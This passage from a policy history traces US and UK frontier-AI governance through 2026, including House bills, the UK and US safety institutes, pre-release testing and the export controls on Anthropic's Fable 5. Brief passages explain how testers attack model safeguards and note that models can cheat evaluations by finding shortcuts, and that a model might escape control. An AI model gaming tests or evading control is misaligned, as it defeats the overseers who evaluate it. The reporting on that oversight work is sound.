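| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access |

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence and 90 days after a full finding. "Catastrophic" meant more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, a crime committed autonomously or a model that escapes control. This process is a weaker version of the independent review that Alstott recommended to the Senate in September 2023 and that Biden's order left out.

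Two details in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) favour developers. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a useful enough model could pass even if it posed a serious danger. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. The European law lets the Commission move its threshold either way.

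House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even a bill that was ready could not pass without floor time.

Outside Congress, the groups that had competed for attention in 2023 were by then asking for some of the same things. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen joined the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety in demanding binding standards written by government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The letter describes the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", words that many consumer advocates would have avoided three years earlier. It cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers, which suggests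 that events had done more than argument to bring the groups closer to agreement.

Companies were also drafting legislation, and in October Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Lawmakers had more drafts to choose from than in 2023, and now had to watch for this risk.

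### Three bills at the end of the year

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

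| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards; the Secretary can block release |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Licence conditions | Yes |
| Republican backing | None formally; talks with Obernolte continue | None | Maloy |

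MONITOR is the closest to the licensing that Altman, Alstott, Blumenthal and Hawley promoted in 2023. SAFE AI goes further on testing and would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into building them, and require a set level of human oversight. The 2023 proposals had no real equivalent to these powers. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

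The sponsors have said little about who helped to write these texts. In a release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer, who began studying machine learning at a university while in Congress, said that he and his partners were still taking advice from experts and "safety leaders". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his state. If both men are right about how they learned, the years of briefings did have an effect, though it came after the burst of attention that followed ChatGPT. But neither account identifies a particular adviser or paper, so crediting the network that Open Philanthropy funded would be a guess.

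All three proposals will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those parts would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office.

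## The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models improve. In November 2026, CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year, no permanent director and no power to make a developer hand over a model. Its British counterpart had about eight times that budget and over 100 technical staff, and at the end of that month the prime minister quoted its warnings to Parliament.

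Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which later became CAISI, on 1 November 2023, while she was in London for the Bletchley summit. Rishi Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the next day. Both institutes would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and both drew on the same small group of specialists. Paul Christiano, for example, sat on the British taskforce's advisory board before he took charge of AI safety at the American institute.

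### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The government created UK AISI by giving the Frontier AI Taskforce a more permanent name. The institute kept the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, its researchers and its place inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Parliament passed no law to create it, so ministers could rename or close it without a vote. Its job was to test advanced systems, do research and share what it learned. The government said from the start that the institute was not a regulator.

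Sunak announced in June 2023 that three laboratories would allow testing of their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. In May UK AISI published its first results, on five models it did not name, and released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. According to TIME, the institute had tested 16 models by early 2025, at least three of them before release.

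Labour won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new ministers therefore did not object to the institute, and they talked of giving it a basis in law. Two years later Labour had still not kept its promise, as Ritchie complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie concedes that the case for regulation in 2024 relied on abilities that AI did not yet have, but argues that Anthropic's Mythos model, which uncovered thousands of new security flaws, has since provided the missing evidence.

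In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute. He added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That ended the hope, which Hogarth had encouraged in 2023, that the institute would address other harms after security. Kyle said the rest of its work would stay the same, and the institute did continue to test for dangerous abilities and study how people might lose control of AI systems.

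The people stayed too, although by November 2026 Britain had had two more prime ministers since Sunak, both Labour. Emran Mian, who had defended the taskforce's work to MPs in 2023, is now DSIT's top official. He writes in DSIT's annual report (2026) that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Early in 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, and its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, the GovAI co-founder, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. The government made Leung vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November one of the two directors was Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser on AI.

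The government also put another £120 million into the institute in its October 2026 budget, and £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a way to keep the country safe, spread AI to "every postcode" and help British AI firms grow. The government similarly combined safety spending with plans for growth in 2023.

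### How a pre-release evaluation works

The company and the institute first sign an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding, on what the testers will receive and how both sides will protect secrets. Days or weeks before a launch, the company gives the testers access to a nearly finished model, normally through the kind of connection software developers use. It may also supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that the testers can measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

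The testers then ask the model large sets of questions that software can mark. They also give it tools and a task with many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see how far it gets. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity question it directly, and other staff attack its safeguards. Some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. The results mean little by themselves, so the testers compare them with the scores of older models and human experts.

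A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not draw out its full ability. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a model given more computing power may succeed where it failed before. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". That is a problem for an institute with $10 million a year. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding a shortcut to the answer, a problem CAISI's researchers have written about.

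The testers send their findings to the company, which decides what to fix. The company often summarises the results in the document it publishes with the model, and the institutes may also publish their own account. In November 2024 UK AISI and US AISI released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model went on sale. Their report on OpenAI's o1 came about two weeks after the model's full release. In both cases the company could use the findings before the launch.

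Neither institute can block a model if it finds something serious, but it can tell the company. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It had good reason to fix a security hole in its own product, so the episode shows that the testers were useful but not that a company would obey them if the remedy were an expensive delay.

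An institute can also inform ministers and the security services, who can warn others. In an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that new models could find weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. Such a warning helps businesses defend themselves but leaves the models on the market.

### What UK AISI has reported

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested AI systems since November 2023, but it published its first overall analysis of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, only in December 2025. In its tests, the best systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work they had previously been unable to do. The testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, though this took much longer on some of the newer ones.

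In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on the gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). At the end of November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They added that they remained highly uncertain.

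Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on AI when Britain hosts them in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Sunak had also spoken to company heads in May 2023, but he had no testers of his own to check what they told him. Burnham could quote civil servants who had examined the companies' models for three years, which is probably the clearest benefit of the money Britain put into the taskforce.

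### A small office inside the standards agency

The Biden administration placed US AISI inside NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that maintains weights and measures and writes voluntary technical standards. NIST doesn't regulate anyone, which makes companies more willing to talk to it. It also has a long record in testing software, but it could not match AI companies' pay and had little money to spare. In March 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new institute. The full amount would cover 40 researchers for a year, assuming $250,000 each in pay and overheads, with nothing left for computers.

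In February 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose Elizabeth Kelly as director. Kelly was a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had worked on Biden's executive order. Christiano became head of AI safety in April. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the home of the ARC Evals team that helped the British taskforce. London and Biden's White House had also paired a trusted generalist with a specialist from the safety network. The network's reputation had helped Christiano win the post, but it also made some of his future colleagues suspicious of him. VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism.

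In August 2024 US AISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and would research with it how to measure and reduce risks. The institute, working with UK AISI, would also suggest safety improvements, and the companies could decide how to respond.

The institute survived when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, because it depended on NIST's ordinary powers and budget. Kelly left in February and later joined Anthropic. The administration did not send the institute's staff to that month's international summit in Paris. News outlets then reported that the administration planned to dismiss hundreds of NIST employees who were still on probation, as new federal staff normally are for their first year or two. Such dismissals affect new offices most, because almost everyone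 in them is new.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But Brad Carson, president of ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety rules, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was right about the testing, since CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

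The purpose of the testing did change. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office also assesses foreign AI systems for hidden security flaws and foreign influence, and it is supposed to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus: helping the US economy adopt AI, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, making American systems secure to use, and protecting them from adversaries. The list does not include losing control of an AI system, which Biden's order had named as a danger.

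### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had done alignment research at OpenAI, to run the centre, then removed him in less than a week. 24matins reported in *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026) that his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months without giving a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been the centre's acting head since July, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

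That autumn it also got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new wording, which added no powers, followed a September order from Trump that told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

A bigger change was that the centre stopped speaking publicly about much of its work. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says that Congress started asking about this in August, but Budd's letter came two months earlier. It also says, citing two former officials, that the White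 House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political aides would soften the findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI still published some real technical work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. On 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do harm. Neither document reports how a new American model performed. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had also finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August but had not released it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based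 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody should have to accept what AI systems do on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

### Why the two institutes diverged

| Late 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, no statute | Part of NIST, no statute |
| Yearly budget | About £60 million, before the October increase | $10 million to $11 million |
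| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | A small team that has lost people |
| Leadership | Two directors, a chair and a vice-chair | NIST's director, acting |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Main work | Dangerous abilities, safeguards, research on control | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, Chinese models, voluntary standards |

The £60 million figure is an estimate based on an ABC News report that the American budget was about one-eighth of the British one. That gap explains why the British institute could hire a hundred specialists and the American one could not, but not why CAISI lost two directors in four months or stopped publishing results, since neither saves much money. The administration was not trying to deprive the office of money either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly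 benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The president's 2027 budget would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to a NIST presentation. That would still be only about a third of the British figure.

A change of governing party did less damage to the British institute because Labour had promised to go further than the Conservatives, whereas Trump had campaigned on repealing the order that gave the American institute much of its early work. Yet both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name within four months of each other, and some of CAISI's defenders in Congress are Republicans, including Budd and Jay Obernolte. Party politics explains the upheaval of 2025 fairly well, but it explains less about 2026, when the same administration hired and lost both directors.

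The lack of a statute can't explain the difference either, since neither institute has one. American senators have been trying to pass one since 2024, and congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes the latest version. The bill would set up the centre in law, extend NIST's power to hire technical experts and require outside audits, but testing would remain voluntary. A statute might have made it harder to leave the post of director empty. Britain gets some of the same protection from its permanent civil service. Mian kept his career through two changes of prime minister, whereas an American president can, and expects to, replace an agency's leaders.

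Both offices probably survived because they were useful to security agencies. Lutnick distrusted "safety" but wanted to know whether models could help with cyberattacks and how good China's models were, and CAISI's staff could tell him. This usefulness protected the American office less than the British one. According to Budd's letter, Trump's June 2026 order on AI assigned roles to the Treasury Secretary, the director of the National Security Agency and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The US government has several large agencies that can do technical security work, so it could value the testing and still push CAISI aside. In Britain, by contrast, GCHQ put its director on the taskforce's board in 2023, and a former GCHQ official later ran the institute.

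The best remaining explanation is support from the top combined with continuity of staff. Three successive British prime ministers found the institute useful, and several of the people who set it up in 2023 still run or oversee it. US AISI lost its first director and its sponsor in the Commerce Department within weeks of each other, and nobody of similar standing championed it afterwards. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the political systems and how much from luck.

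### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run joint tests, including in different languages and with models acting as agents, to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. If the results differ between teams, a company could choose the most favourable evaluation.

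In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network shares methods but has no authority over companies or its members. It is also unlikely to produce common rules, because one member government's institute has orders to resist other countries' regulation.

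### Access that companies can refuse

Critics of voluntary testing argue that an institute which depends on companies for access can't risk offending them. They have a good example from the autumn of 2026. In July DSIT had listed the access agreements among the institute's achievements. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Two weeks later Anthropic held back another model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

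By then the White House wanted to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing before release would continue (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

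The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but it showed that the British institute, though better funded, had a weaker claim on the models than the American one. Almost all of the companies it most needed to test were American, and its money, staff and continuity could not make up for that. Its access depended on the companies' consent and, as it turned out, on Washington's. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as carefully balancing its access to developers against louder calls for regulation.

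British officials reply that technical capacity has to come first. A regulator that can't evaluate a model has to believe what the developer says, and a law written without that knowledge may require the wrong tests. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government said that UK AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators. The argument was strong in 2023, when DSIT had one researcher with frontier experience and nobody knew which tests worked. It is weaker now that the government has over 100 technical staff, three years of results and a published list of what the tests still miss. The European Union passed legal duties in 2024 and asked experts to work out the details afterwards.

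Companies might also share less if the institute's findings could lead to fines. This is a real drawback, because a more hostile relationship could discourage the kind of cooperation OpenAI showed when it quickly repaired ChatGPT Agent. One answer would be to separate the testers from the regulator, as the FRONTIER bill does by giving inspection to licensed verifiers and enforcement to the Commerce Secretary.

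After an AI security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter, published by UK Parliament, the committee raised concerns that Matt Clifford, who had helped design the taskforce, had taken a global lobbying job. Another letter from UK Parliament complained that the institute had left a committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. In November Burnham included independent verification of AI development among the principles he plans to take to the G20, but he did not say whether British law would require it.

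## The US reversal of 2025 and the return of model testing in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. For more than a year afterwards, his administration argued that safety rules mostly slowed American companies down. But in June 2026, it asked developers to show the government their most capable models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and got OpenAI to limit a launch.

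### A signature was enough

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and gave no separate reason for including the one on AI. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says Trump called the requirement to share test results one of Biden's most "radical practices", but the order uses that phrase for Biden's policies in general. Trump gave specific reasons three days later in Order 14179, which described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with the new policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days.

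The complaint about barriers was weak as a description of what had happened, since Biden's order had not let anyone stop a release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from a think tank close to the Democrats, says the order placed only two main kinds of regulation on AI and cloud companies, both small. The complaint made more sense as a prediction, since reporting rules can grow into approval rules. The Republicans had also campaigned on a pledge to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation".

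Trump could end the reporting duty with a signature because the Commerce Department had never finished its regulation on quarterly reports. A finished regulation would have stayed in force until the department published another one to remove it, normally after a period for public comment. That would have delayed the repeal by some months but probably not prevented it, because a 1996 law lets Congress strike down recent regulations by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both houses.

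Biden's staff must have understood that a later president could revoke the AI order. Biden had revoked several of Trump's orders on his first day in office in 2021, and about five weeks after Biden signed the AI order, Trump promised to cancel it. It is less clear how much weight they gave this risk. They probably went ahead because Congress had no bill ready, and because an order could produce tests, guidance and trained staff that might outlast it.

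### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at the international summit in Paris that followed those at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules in particular. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which about 60 countries, including China, had accepted.

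Vance also argued that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. Deborah Raji had made much the same point in 2023 against RAND's licensing proposals. Vance added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but this received much less attention than his line about hand-wringing.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. He thought governments were moving too slowly to keep up with AI and giving too little time to security risks. Vance's position depended on the dangers remaining hypothetical for a while, but within sixteen months his own administration had decided that one of them was real.

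### What the Action Plan kept

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It carried the names of Michael Kratsios, the White House science director; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser. Most of its recommendations were about removing rules, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. But it also said that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and it told CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for such risks. It recommended research on how models work internally and how to control them.

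Technology companies and supporters of open models welcomed the plan, and Just Security reported that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of its recommendations. The revocation therefore removed less than the speeches suggested.

| Biden-era measure | What the Trump administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | Revoked the order behind them and put no federal duty in their place |
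| Minimum practices for the government's own AI | Rewrote them in April for "high-impact" AI, keeping tests, monitoring and human oversight but dropping the duty to reduce discrimination |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Ordered a new version in May; the Action Plan asked for enforcement in place of suppliers' own assurances |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed it CAISI and kept its voluntary agreements |
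| Chip export controls on China | Kept the legal structure and later loosened the limits |

The measures that survived were either useful to the government itself or related to a danger that national security officials recognised. The loss of the developers' reports mattered because the government no longer had any right to know that a company was training an unusually large model. Those reports were also the measure closest to what the preparation network had proposed. On discrimination, the federal rules lost the part most important to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, although agencies kept much of the procedure.

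### Three attempts to stop the states

With the federal duty gone, only state legislatures might still regulate frontier developers in the US. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who had accused RAND of writing Biden's order, led the push for the ban in the Senate, where it became a condition for receiving federal money. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defence act.

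Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. DWT (2025), a law firm, notes that the administration objected to a "patchwork" of different state rules, and DWT expected states to challenge any concrete federal step. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), the order set up a team in the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws and revived the funding conditions that Congress had not enacted. Orrick says the order gave the attorney general the power to sue, but the Justice Department could already sue states, so the order added only a dedicated team and an instruction to look for cases.

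The order also directed White House advisers to seek a single federal framework from Congress that would override state laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were among those who opposed an earlier draft, and that the final version limited what the proposed federal law could override, with exceptions that included state laws on child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed an override by December 2026.

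California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold used in the 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and his co-authors and in Biden's order. New York passed a similar law. The network's threshold was no longer in federal policy, but it was now in state law, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

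### Mythos and the June order

The administration changed its position after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to that announcement. Warnings about biological weapons in 2023 had relied largely on predictions and inconclusive experiments, but when a model finds thousands of real software flaws, the software's owners can check them. A weakness in banking software also concerns the Treasury Secretary, regardless of his views on superintelligence.

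Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still praises the administration for refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a procedure with several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting others.
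2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and repair flaws before attackers do.

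The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public launch may be later still. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which is longer than some companies now take to replace a model. The order made all of this voluntary and said that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to work out the details in consultation with NIST and others, but the order did not name CAISI.

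The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order mainly as a way to strengthen cyber defence. That description fits most of the order's tasks, such as setting up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The voluntary design had clear weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding. The government would also collect sensitive details of models and software flaws in one place, which might attract attackers.

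### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days after the voluntary system began, the government used compulsion. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class, for general use. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes what followed. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that people could get past the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide on a response. In several tense calls, officials asked Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily.

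When they failed to persuade him, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A rule about foreigners could affect American customers because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, and a service open to anyone with an account can't easily check its users' citizenship.

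RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the stated reason was concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, wording that comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Biden's lawyers had found no clear power to block an American model, but Trump's officials found one in this export law.

The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had been given a fair chance. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official says innovation remained the top priority but "our hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to fix the problem. Anthropic published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report.

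Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging the dispute, since the classified test meant to define a dangerous model was not due until August. Many suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over limits on the military use of its models and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". A White House official told Axios that the two matters were unrelated. The Center for American Progress distrusts the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called this an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

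By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was choosing which companies could use Anthropic's most advanced model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored the models the next day.

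### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began instead with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. In a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch, and the models became public the next day, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

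OpenAI lost 13 days and Anthropic 19. Those delays are short, but OpenAI's came before the voluntary framework had been written and two weeks after the government shut down a rival's product. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system an involuntary preapproval regime for frontier models. The foundation is on the right, so the complaint came from conservatives as well as Democrats. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, which had been Trump's argument against Biden's order. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry now wished for a return to Biden-style regulation.

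Companies had reasons to prefer the older kind, because they could read a published reporting threshold before spending a billion dollars on a model. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order was not much of a change, because the administration had always preferred broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. That seems right about the method, but the decision to use it on AI models was new.

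### The closed framework

The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but it did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and from the companies involved. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft in July. Cairncross's office then met those three and Meta, and told them that the framework would exclude models anyone can download, according to Coleman. Excluding these models leaves a serious gap if they become good enough at cyberattacks, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also names Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see the details.

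In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covered, who could see the framework, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question mattered directly to British testers, after that autumn's dispute over who would see American models first. Conner also argued in the Center for American Progress article that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one.

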